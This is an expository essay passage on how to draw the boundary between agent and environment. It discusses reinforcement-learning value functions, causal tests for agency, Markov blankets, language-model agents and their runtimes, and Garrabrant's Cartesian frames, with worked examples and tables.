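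The answer also depends on how the driver works out where he is. The figure of 3/5 comes from counting arrivals at exits, as thirding does. A halfer would count trips instead. A third of trips end at the first exit, and on the rest he is equally likely to be at either exit, so he would give the first exit a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3. Continuing would then be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so he would want to continue more often than he planned. He would settle on continuing with a probability of about 0.74, which earns 1.32 per trip instead of the planned 1.33.

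## Where the line between agent and environment falls

The standard model takes the boundary between agent and environment as given. It requires only two functions that exchange symbols, and the same system can often be divided into such a pair in many ways. In a heating system, the agent could be the thermostat with its sensor, the thermostat without it, or the thermostat and boiler together. Modellers usually pick a line that seems natural, such as a person's skin or a machine's case, but moving the line can change which policy is best and whether there seems to be an agent at all.

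### Moving the line in a learning program

A program that learns to play video games often shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network, which estimates the future reward from each action. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that we can treat the shrinking step as part of the agent or as part of the environment. The program does the same calculations either way, but the agent observes the full screen if the step is part of the agent and the small image if it is part of the environment.

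Suppose the player in a game takes an upper or a lower route, and then a light turns green or red. Pressing the button of the same colour earns 1, and pressing the other earns nothing. The light turns green with probability 0.9 after the upper route and 0.6 after the lower one. Taking the lower route also earns a bonus of 0.05. The light is so small that it disappears when the program shrinks the image.

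| Policy | Value if the agent observes the full screen | Value if it observes the small image |
|---|---|---|
| Upper route, always press green | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lower route, always press green | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Upper route, match the light | 1.00 | not available |
| Lower route, match the light | 1.05 | not available |

If the agent includes the shrinking step, the best policy is to take the lower route and match the light, which has a value of 1.05. If the agent is only the network, the best policy is to take the upper route and press green, which has a value of 0.90. But the value of any policy the program can carry out is the same in both cases, because we could measure it by running the program many times and averaging the scores, without deciding where the agent begins.

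The disagreement therefore comes from policies that the program cannot carry out as it stands. Matching the light is possible only if somebody rewrites the shrinking step. A designer who can rewrite that step should count it as part of the agent, and one who can't should count it as part of the environment.

A mismatch between two boundaries can also mislead a learner. An expert who sees the full screen always takes the lower route when he demonstrates the game. A network that copies him but sees only the small image can earn at most 0.65, even though it could earn 0.90 on the other route. Jiang proves a similar result for a game without the bonus, where the expert has no reason to prefer either route, so his choice of route doesn't help the network.

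Theorems about learning can depend on the boundary too. Jiang's smallest example has a single action and two equally likely situations. The action earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second, and the learner, which cannot tell them apart, estimates 0.5 for both. For this example, with unlimited data, a standard theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least

v* − 2√ε

where v* is the highest possible value, here 0.5, and ε is the average squared error of the learner's estimates. If the two situations count as different observations, each estimate is off by 0.5, so ε is 0.25 and the guarantee is −0.5. This is worthless, since no reward is below 0. If they count as one observation, the estimate is exactly right and the guarantee is 0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both versions.

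At the extreme, the line could run just outside the game console's memory, so that the agent observes everything in it. The memory includes the state of the pseudorandom number generator, a routine whose output only looks random. An agent that observed this state could predict every roll of the dice, leaving no chance in the game. Jiang notes that some planning programs in effect use this boundary, because they save and restore the console's memory to try different moves. Researchers have trained networks that receive only the screen as input to copy the moves these planners choose.

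Jiang's remedy is to state assumptions and guarantees in terms of the learner's own estimates, averaged over data it could naturally collect. Whether such statements are true does not depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. He does not want to abandon the usual theory, which is easier to work with mathematically.

### Four conditions for agency

People agree that a game-playing program contains an agent somewhere, but they dispute whether some other systems contain one at all. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that whether a system has this capacity depends on choices made by whoever describes the system, and they call a set of such choices a reference frame.

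Abel and colleagues claim that each of four conditions for agency depends on a frame. They take the conditions largely from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must be an individual with a boundary between it and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal.

The example for individuality comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person holding a stick can examine it or use it to feel their way, and in the second case it seems natural to count the stick as part of the person.

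A system is the source of its actions only if it does more than pass on a push from outside. A bird flapping its wings does more than that, unlike a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. Telling such cases apart requires a causal model, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes, as Kenton, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in *Discovering Agents* (2022).

Goals raise a different problem, because every system that produces outputs behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

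Whether an agent is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour count. A fixed policy seems adaptive because it gives different actions for different observations, but in another sense it is not, because the rule that connects observations to actions never changes.

The household thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 can pass or fail all four tests:

| Condition | A choice on which it passes | A choice on which it fails |
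|---|---|---|
| Individuality | the case on the wall is a separate system | the case is one component of the heating system |
| Source of action | its own switch turns on the boiler | the owner who set the dial turns on the boiler |
| Goal | "keep the room near 20 degrees" is a useful summary of what it does | the wiring diagram already explains everything it does |
| Adaptivity | its output changes with the temperature | its rule never changes |

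Abel and colleagues conclude that agency itself depends on a frame, since it requires all four conditions. They describe the argument as purely philosophical, and leave to later work a mathematical definition of frames, a formal proof and a principle for choosing between frames.

### Whether relative means arbitrary

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their examples support. The examples show that two plausible frames can lead to different conclusions about many systems, but not that all frames are equally good or that there is room for doubt about every system. A property can be relative without being a matter of opinion, as speed is. A passenger walking through a train may be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and 105 relative to the ground. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the speed of the train can convert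 one into the other. There is no such conversion rule for agency yet.

Individuality's dependence on the boundary seems harmless, because different boundaries pick out different systems. A thermostat weighs less than a thermostat and a boiler together, but that doesn't make weight arbitrary. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case does not rest on individuality alone.

The choice of causal variables determines which questions a model can answer, but once we have chosen them, experiments settle the answers. Some choices are mistakes, such as leaving out the thing an agent wants. The method of Kenton and colleagues will then misidentify whatever directly causes that thing as what the agent wants. A modeller can discover the error by adding the missing variable.

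Asking whether a system is adaptive can mean asking whether its output depends on its input or whether its rule changes with experience. The thermostat's output depends on the temperature, but its rule does not change with experience. Both statements are true in every frame, so the only disagreement is over which property to call "adaptive".

The argument about goals is harder to answer, because behaviour alone never identifies a single goal. But a zero reward function fits all behaviour only because it favours no action over any other, so it predicts nothing. The goal of always setting 20 degrees does predict what the broken thermostat will do, though no better than saying that it is stuck. Someone has to decide how much a goal must improve our predictions before it counts. Whether a thermostat qualifies as an agent depends on that decision, while a person or a strong chess program qualifies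 under any reasonable standard.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve something. He called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance, and distinguished it from two more detailed ones, the design stance and the physical stance. When we take the intentional stance towards a chess computer, we treat it as something that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predict that it will make a good move. When we take the design stance, we rely on knowing what each part of the program is for. When we take the physical stance, we calculate what the computer's circuits will do.

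How useful the intentional stance is depends partly on who is using it. The computer's opponent will find it indispensable, but a technician looking for a faulty chip will not. It offers very little to anyone dealing with the thermostat, because the rule "on below 19, off above 21" is as short as any description of a goal and more precise.

In 2018, Laurent Orseau and two co-authors tried to make the idea exact by measuring how much an assumed goal compresses a description of a system's behaviour. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. If the system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too short to compress. The measure also depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count a rock as an agent if the rock happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe.

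*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses consistency as its criterion instead of usefulness. The test is whether we can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden state in a partially observable Markov decision process. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden state. These "actions" exist only in the interpretation, because the machine cannot affect its real surroundings. Consistency is therefore a weak test on its own, since it shows that a description in terms of beliefs and actions is possible but not whether anything in the world corresponds to the actions.

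### A causal test

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. The rock in the pipe fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit passes, because it would charge different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

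Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left one. The mouse can go either way, but the floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side. If it tries to go right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows what happens when we move the cheese or make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side:

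| Situation | Chance of cheese if it tries to go left | Chance of cheese if it tries to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese on the left with probability 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Slips with probability 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Given enough trials to notice either change, a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will switch from right to left, while a clockwork mouse that always goes right will not.

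We can also find out what the mouse wants by giving it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that works on mechanised causal graphs, which have separate variables for an action and for the policy behind it. They prove that the algorithm correctly identifies every decision and goal under certain assumptions, mainly that agents always respond optimally to changes they know about and that each agent can affect its goal directly enough for the experiments to detect.

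Surprisingly, a thermostat isn't an agent by this test. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, but the finished policy generally stays the same if the environment changes later.

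This moves the boundary in time as well as in space, and it explains where the thermostat's apparent purpose comes from. It also makes the test's result depend on how long we allow for adaptation. In the standard model, a policy takes in the whole history, so a fixed policy could detect that its steering works backwards and compensate without any change to its code. Such a policy would pass the test if the experiment lasted long enough, but fail if it ended after one step.

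The choice of variables also affects where the line falls, as Kenton and colleagues show with a common design for learning programs. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. Another, the actor, takes the action that the critic rates highest. Two models of this design can both be correct but contain different numbers of agents. In a detailed model, the actor and the critic are separate agents. The actor responds only to the critic's ratings, and the critic's only goal is to make accurate predictions. A coarser model leaves out the ratings and has a single agent whose goal is reward.

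A third model, which keeps the ratings but treats the actor as a mechanism, is wrong. It implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward, when the whole system plainly works to increase it. Two different lines can therefore both be right while another is wrong, which is a good reason not to call the choice of line arbitrary.

Kenton and colleagues used the same method to correct a published analysis of a recommender system. Some critics worry that such systems push people towards extreme opinions because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for predicted clicks from a model of the user instead of real clicks, and concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, point out that this conclusion depends on where the user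 model comes from. If developers train it on people's past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the model, and so changes what the system recommends. By the causal test, the system is then influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

The algorithm also makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. If a person and a helpful robot have exactly the same goal, it identifies them as one agent. It misses an agent that can affect its goal only by changing how somebody else behaves.

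### Markov blankets

Probability theory offers a criterion for drawing this line that does not depend on goals. In a causal graph, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Once we know the values of all the variables in the blanket, the rest of the graph provides no further information about the original variable.

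*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in the house, movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and the alarm prompts a neighbour to phone. The blanket of "movement" contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it is a rival explanation for the alarm, so if the alarm is ringing, learning of a surge makes movement less likely. The neighbour's call is outside the blanket because it is evidence of movement only through the alarm, and adds nothing once we know the alarm went off.

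In the standard model, the history of actions and percepts plays a role similar to that of a Markov blanket. Given the complete history, an agent's internal workings carry no further information about the hidden state. This doesn't necessarily justify looking for blankets in nature and calling whatever is inside one an agent.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers have done this as part of the free energy principle, which holds that living things survive by minimising a quantity that measures, roughly, how badly their expectations fit what they sense. They divide the blanket into sensory states, which the outside world influences, and active states, which make up the rest. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) argues that every living system has such a blanket, which defines its boundary "in a statistical sense". Systems with smaller blankets, such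 as cells, can combine into a larger system with a blanket of its own.

The standard demonstration is a simulation Friston published in 2013. In it, particles drift through a fluid and affect their neighbours through mechanical and electrochemical forces. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside of a system and calculated their blanket. The particles in the blanket turned out to surround the eight, rather like a cell membrane.

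Bruineberg and colleagues find this less impressive than it looks. When forces act only over short distances, the particles that directly influence a cluster will naturally be the ones around it. The calculation also included electrochemical influences but not mechanical ones, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have changed the result. They compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which help us describe a mountain but are not part of it. They object that researchers go from a blanket in a model to a physical boundary in the world without justifying the step.

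Their main counterexample is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine make the leg kick, and they fire if a doctor's hammer strikes below the knee or if the patient's brain sends a command. If we take the command as the inside of the system, the command's blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it affects. But the blanket also includes the hammer, because the hammer is another direct cause of their firing, so the hammer counts as part of the patient's boundary.

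The boundary depends on how much detail the modeller includes. The hammer acts on a tendon, and only the tendon's signal reaches the spine. Adding the tendon to the graph moves the hammer outside the blanket and puts the tendon on it, which seems much more sensible. But there is no obvious place to stop adding detail. A nerve connects the tendon to the neurons, and chemicals cross a gap at the end of the nerve. With enough detail, the patient's boundary ends up deep inside her own body.

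Defenders of the theory accept some of this. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes the boundaries of blankets as "essentially relative and variable", with blankets nested inside other blankets almost without end. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) object to the sharp division between blankets as tools and blankets as real boundaries, and propose a continuum instead.

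*On Bayesian mechanics* offers another defence, arguing that essentially all physical systems have blankets. For a very general class of random systems, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the system grows. If so, a modeller can expect to find a blanket. But rocks would then have blankets too, so having one cannot be what makes something an agent.

The commentary *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that an agent making decisions needs some idea of where it ends and the world begins, because to work out what its actions cause, it has to distinguish changes it made from changes it merely observed. A statistical boundary that the agent knows nothing about would not help it do this, so the commentary locates the Markov blanket "in the eye of the beholder".

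### What survives at a distance

A boundary can also come from ignoring detail. An astronomer who predicts the motion of two distant stars needs the mass, position and velocity of each, and can ignore the currents of gas inside them. Computers allow a similar simplification. When a laptop adds two numbers, billions of voltages change inside it, but someone across the room can learn only what appears on the screen.

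We can define actions and observations in the same way. An agent's actions are the facts about it that still affect distant things, and its observations are the facts about distant things that still affect it. Everything in between, such as air, cables and stray vibrations, blurs the other details. On this account, a sharp line between agent and environment appears only when we simplify the full physical description to one in which the two affect each other through a small number of summaries.

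It often doesn't matter exactly where we draw the line between agent and environment. We could say that a person's observations begin at the surface of the eye, the retina or the optic nerve, and the model would be nearly the same, because all three carry much the same information about a distant tree. But a dualistic model can break down when an agent affects its own observations in ways the model leaves out. For example, a thermostat's circuits may warm its own sensor. A model that describes the thermostat's action only as "heating on" omits this effect, and the circuits are too close to the sensor for the effect to fade with distance.

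In this account, the agent can be wrong about its own observations, whereas in the standard model it always knows exactly which percept it received. If an observation is a fact about the distant world, the signal that reaches the agent may distort it.

What counts as far away still depends on the purpose. Noise hides the laptop's voltages from someone reading the screen, but a spy with a sensitive antenna might recover some of them. Separability also isn't enough for agency, since a rock too affects distant things only through a few summaries, such as its mass. Like Markov blankets, this criterion suggests where a line could be drawn, but we need something like the causal test to decide whether there is an agent on one side of it.

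### Language models and the software that runs them

For many current AI systems, it is unclear which part is the agent. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that consist of a language model and a runtime, the ordinary software that runs the model and connects it to the world. Suppose a user asks such an agent to book a train ticket. The runtime writes a prompt with the request and a list of tools, such as a timetable search. The model outputs some reasoning and a command. The runtime carries out the command, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. It repeats these steps until it reaches a stopping condition.

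The runtime does much of what we expect an agent to do itself. It determines which tools the model has, what the model can remember, what happens after an error and when the task is over. The paper uses the term "Cartesian cut" for the boundary between the model and the runtime, which exchange only text and structured commands. In the brain, by contrast, the systems that predict, remember and control movement are densely connected and work together continuously.

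If we draw the line around the model, its actions are pieces of text and the runtime is part of its environment. If we draw it around both, the actions are searches and purchases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model writes a valid purchase command 90 per cent of the time, and that the runtime lets it try up to three times. If the errors are independent, the model's success rate is 0.9, while the combined system's is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999. The line also affects how we describe memory. If the runtime shortens old messages to save space, the environment is rewriting the model's memory, as in Orseau and Ring's examples, but for the combined system the shortening is part of how the agent remembers.

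Drawing the line between the model and its tools has practical advantages. Developers can record everything that crosses the line, block certain tools, or require permission before a purchase, without retraining the model. The model is also quite competent from the start, because it has learned from text in which people recorded how they solved similar tasks.

But the model receives only what the runtime puts into words. Small changes in the wording of a prompt or the format of a command can alter the system's behaviour even when the task stays the same. If a new format reduced the rate of valid commands from 90 to 50 per cent, the combined success rate would fall from 0.999 to 0.875. A model may therefore seem less capable than it is because its runtime suits it badly, and a small fix to the runtime may reveal abilities that earlier tests missed.

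*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this design with two others. In the first, people keep the power to act and use models only to advise, plan or check. This limits what the system can do directly, but people may still follow its bad advice. The second is a single system trained to handle perception, memory and action together. It might cope better with disturbances, but outsiders would have fewer points at which to inspect or stop it.

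Training can shift control from the runtime to the model even if the software between them stays the same. A model trained on long tasks and rewarded for the results may learn for itself when to retry, what to write down and when to stop. The paper predicts that this trend will continue unless developers deliberately resist it. Companies may also sell the model and runtime as one product, so that users don't see the line between them even though it still exists.

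We could use the causal test to find out how far control has moved by changing what a tool does and seeing what adapts. For example, we could make the timetable search return arrivals instead of departures. If the model adjusts its commands in response, that part of the control lies in the model. If nothing improves until a developer rewrites the runtime, it lies with the runtime and the people who maintain it.

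Where to draw the line depends on what we want to know. Someone testing whether a product is safe to release should treat the model and its runtime as one agent, because people will use them together. Someone deciding whether to publish the model itself has to consider the runtimes that other people might build around it.

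## Cartesian frames and the choice of how to divide the world

A language model and its runtime can count as one agent or as two systems, so a mathematical language that describes both divisions and relates them would be useful. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, introduced one in 2020, called Cartesian frames. He starts from a set W of possible worlds, each a complete course of events, and treats any division into agent and environment as one way to describe how those worlds come about.

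A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set X of options for the environment, and a function

f : A × X → W

where f(a, x) is the world that results if the agent takes option a and the environment takes option x. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present the theory to philosophers as a way to study acts themselves, before asking which act is best. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces.

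The standard model fits this pattern if A contains deterministic policies, X contains deterministic environments and W contains histories, since each pair of a policy and an environment produces one history. But a frame need not have separate actions, percepts or time steps, and we can define many different frames over the same W.

### The umbrella matrix

Suppose a woman is going out and must decide whether to take an umbrella before she can find out the weather. Her frame is a matrix with a row for each of her options and a column for each of the environment's:

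| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

An event is a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. The agent can ensure an event if some row contains only worlds in that set, and prevent it if some row contains none of them. She controls an event if she can do both. In this matrix she controls whether she has an umbrella. She can neither ensure nor prevent rain, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

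If she can look out of the window first, she has two more options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

She now also controls whether she is properly equipped, meaning that she has an umbrella in the rain or none in the sun. Her options can be described in two ways, and the matrix gives no reason to prefer either. The more natural description treats taking and leaving the umbrella as her basic options and the other two as combinations of them. The alternative treats suiting the weather and defying it as basic, which makes "take it" the complicated policy of suiting the weather if it rains and defying it if it is sunny.

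Garrabrant also adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes the earth before the agent is born. Every row now contains the world "meteor", so no event can have one row entirely inside it and another entirely outside it, and she controls nothing. She can still ensure that there is either a meteor or an umbrella. If we assume that no meteor strikes, we delete the column and she regains her control. A row can thus include worlds in which the agent never exists, unlike a policy in the standard model.

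### Observing as being able to respond

The agent observes an event S if, for any two options a and b, she has an option c that has the same result as a when S happens and the same result as b when it does not. For every x,

f(c, x) = f(a, x) if f(c, x) is in S

f(c, x) = f(b, x) if f(c, x) is not in S

In the two-row matrix she does not observe rain, because no row combines "take it" in the rain with "leave it" in the sun. The four-row matrix has a row for every combination of a choice in the rain and a choice in the sun, so there she does observe rain.

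The definition does not require a sensor, signal or input channel. If she never looked outside but could tell her brother to bring the umbrella only if it rained, or only if it was sunny, she would have the same four rows and would still observe rain under the definition. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* lists several equivalent definitions, one of which describes the agent as a team of specialists. One specialist's choice takes effect only if it rains, and the other's only if it is sunny. Each has two choices, so the team has four options.

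An agent with only one option observes every event, because any policy conditional on the event reduces to that option. A prisoner in a windowless cell who can do nothing therefore "observes" the weather. Garrabrant accepts this because, in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on. The definition captures an agent's freedom to respond to an event, which usually but not always accompanies knowledge of it.

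### Why no agent observes what it controls

Garrabrant proved that an agent cannot both observe and control the same event S if the environment has at least one option. Suppose that in some column, option a leads to a world outside S and option b leads to a world inside it. If the agent observes S, it must have an option c whose result matches a's when c's result is inside S and matches b's when c's result is outside. Both cases are contradictory, because a's result is outside S and b's is inside. So if the agent observes S, every column must lie entirely inside S or entirely outside it, which means the agent cannot control S.

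To control S, the agent needs one row entirely inside S and another entirely outside. Every column would then contain worlds inside S and worlds outside it, which we have just ruled out. By the same reasoning, if an agent can both observe and ensure an event, the event happens in every world in the matrix. *Finite Factored Sets LW transcript with running commentary* mentions that Ramana Kumar has formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a system in which a computer checks proofs.

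A person can see at noon that a light is on and switch it off before one o'clock without contradicting the theorem. She observes whether the light is on at noon and controls whether it is on at one o'clock, and these are different events.

An agent in a Cartesian frame cannot observe what it controls, so a woman playing Transparent Newcomb against a perfect predictor cannot observe whether the big box is full, even though she can see into it. She controls whether it is full because she can ensure that it is by adopting the policy of taking only that box when she sees it full, and prevent it by adopting the policy of taking both. The standard model would count what she sees as an ordinary percept. Garrabrant makes a similar point in the last instalment of his series, *Category-theory-first approaches*, about an agent that receives a proof of what it is going to do. The agent's choice determines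 whether it gets the proof, so he thinks the full proof cannot be a true input.

Abel and colleagues prove that a related tension can arise between an agent's empowerment, meaning its ability to influence what it will observe, and its plasticity, meaning its capacity to adapt to what it observes. Both are measured as amounts of information. An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. Their result keeps the fixed interface and allows for degrees of influence and adaptation, whereas Garrabrant's theorem needs no interface but treats observation and control as all or nothing.

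### Equivalent frames and coarser worlds

If the woman can carry her umbrella in either hand, and the worlds do not differ by hand, the matrix has two identical rows. Two frames are equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns leaves the same matrix, apart from labels and order. Savage also counted acts with the same outcomes as one act, and this equivalence applies the same rule to the environment's options.

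Whether two rows are duplicates depends on how much detail the worlds contain. To move to a coarser description, we choose a function p that sends each detailed world to a less detailed one, and replace every entry w in the matrix with p(w). In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone can ask for chocolate or not. There may be only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate, so the matrix has four columns. If the worlds record only how much she enjoys her snack, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, two columns are enough:

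| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Do not ask | 2 | 2 |

A coarser description can also change what an agent observes. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, another part of Garrabrant's series, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer makes the machine hot. It can also guess without thinking, or waste energy and then guess. The table shows whether its answer is right and how hot it gets:

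| Strategy | Number is prime | Number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Compute, answer incorrectly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| Guess "prime" | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Guess "not prime" | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy, say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy, say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

If we ignore the heat, the last two rows duplicate the two guesses. The other four rows contain every combination of answers, so the machine observes whether the number is prime. If we include the heat, the machine no longer observes this, because combining the two cool guesses would require an option that is right and cool in both columns, and it has none.

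In general, an agent that observes an event in a detailed description also observes it in any coarser description that can still express it, but the agent may observe an event in the coarser description without observing it in the detailed one. Whether the agent can ensure or control such an event does not depend on the level of detail.

The heat is a trace left by finding something out, and a sufficiently detailed description of any physical agent would presumably include some such trace. A real agent described in full detail might therefore observe almost nothing by this definition. We can say that it observes things only if we ignore much of what goes on inside it. The standard model also leaves out these details, by treating the agent as a function from the start.

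Ignoring the heat can also change which option appears best. In the coarse description, computing the answer has no downside, but if overheating is worse than a mistake, the machine should guess. This is Savage's problem of how small a world may be. Garrabrant and colleagues hope frames will help by connecting levels of description, but they offer no general test of whether a description is detailed enough.

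### Teams and commitments

Game theory can divide the world into several agents, but it has no good way to represent one agent inside another. In an example from the Alignment Newsletter, Alice and Bob can each press a big red button, and the worlds record only whether anyone did. The team has two options, pressing and not pressing, and its environment has only one, so it controls whether the button gets pressed. In Alice's own frame, Bob is part of the environment:

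| | Bob presses | Bob does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice does not press | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that someone presses the button but cannot prevent it, so she does not control it. If we write A₁ for Alice's options, A₂ for Bob's and X for those of everything else, we can get both frames from one function by moving a bracket:

Team: (A₁ × A₂) × X → W

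Alice: A₁ × (A₂ × X) → W

Alice is a subagent of the team. Her frame and Bob's do not fully determine the team's, because each shows only that somebody else can press the button. There might be a third member, Charlie. This ambiguity would disappear if the worlds recorded who pressed the button.

Garrabrant also counts an agent that has made a commitment as a subagent of its earlier self. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of a driver whose enjoyment of a trip may depend on the weather:

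| | Rainy | Cloudy | Sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, she deletes the last row. *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* explains that a commitment leaves an agent with fewer options, while a team member has less refined options than the team. A commitment can never increase what an agent can ensure, but it may increase what the agent observes. If the driver commits to the highway, she has only one row left, so she trivially observes everything, as the prisoner does.

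One definition covers both kinds of subagent. Take two frames over W, (A, X, f) and (B, Y, g). A translation from the first to the second consists of a function u from A to B and a function v from Y to X such that, for every a and y,

f(a, v(y)) = g(u(a), y)

The agent with options A is a subagent of the agent with options B if every x in X equals v(y) for some translation and some y. For Alice, the translation depends on whether Bob presses. If he does not, u sends each of her options to the team option of the same name. If he does, u sends both to "press". In effect, a subagent plays a game that helps determine which option the larger agent takes. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that we can reach any subagent in two steps, first letting the larger agent make a commitment and then picking out a member of the resulting team. Either step may change nothing.

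A subagent doesn't have to be weaker in any ordinary sense. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between cake and pie, and Alice can pick either one or leave the decision to Bob. She is a subagent of the team. But if she commits to not delegating, she can choose cake or pie whatever Bob does, and her frame becomes equivalent to the team's. The team is therefore also a subagent of Alice, although their original frames are not equivalent.

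Garrabrant and colleagues suggest using frames to ask whether rational people can form an irrational group, since the same standard of rationality can apply to both. Take a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the twins' game. In each player's frame, defecting earns her 1 more whatever the other player does. In the team's frame, the options include mutual cooperation, worth 4 in total, and mutual defection, worth 2. So if both players choose the best row of their own matrix, the team chooses badly. The frames make this conflict explicit, but they don't determine whether a player should reason as an individual or as part of the team.

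### Recovering the order of events

A frame has no built-in notion of time, but we can recover one by moving an agent's earlier choices into the environment. *Category-theory-first approaches* gives an example in which Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe has four options, because she can choose 0, choose 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef has eight, because he picks the first digit and one of four rules for responding to Zoe's digit.

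Yosef does not observe the second digit in this frame, because two of the columns contain both of its values. In those columns Zoe copies or reverses the first digit, so her choice depends on his. But once he has chosen the first digit, we can treat it as part of the environment. The four columns then correspond to the four possible pairs of opening digits, and Yosef has 16 options, one for each way of making the last digit depend on the first two. In this new frame, he observes the second digit.

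Garrabrant proved that as we move more of the past into the environment, the agent never gains control of an event and never loses the ability to observe one. In the standard model, the order of actions and percepts is part of the definition. With Cartesian frames, some of that order follows from which events an agent can respond to at each stage, although someone still has to specify the stages.

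He wondered whether the observations an agent gains over time are the same as those it gains from a coarser description. A reply to the post gives some evidence that they are not. Moving choices into the environment leaves the set of possible worlds in the matrix unchanged, so it cannot have the same effect as ignoring the prime-number machine's heat.

### What frames take for granted

With a fixed interface, we must decide, for instance, whether a speaker's action is the movement of her mouth or the words she says. In a Cartesian frame, she controls both, so we do not have to choose. We can also compare different boundaries between agent and environment using the same set of worlds.

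But Cartesian frames take the agent's options as given. Emmy, who is certain to take the ten-dollar bill, could not work out what would happen if she took the five. A frame for her situation has a row for each bill, so whoever writes it down has already answered that question. The theory does not derive the rows from her program or from the laws of physics. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, says that because frames take choice as fundamental, we cannot apply them directly to deterministic physical laws. They describe what agency looks like from the inside, once we have decided to treat something as able to choose.

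To show how little this requires, Shah treats the earth's atmosphere as an agent that "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, while the ice sheets either melt or do not:

| | Ice melts | Ice does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| Trap sunlight | hot | neutral |
| Do not trap it | neutral | cool |

The atmosphere can prevent a hot world and ensure one that is at least neutral, but it controls nothing. Shah chose the example because nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent, yet the definition allows it. He warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network. Cartesian frames let us state precisely that agency depends on how we divide the world, but they don't provide a rule for choosing a division.

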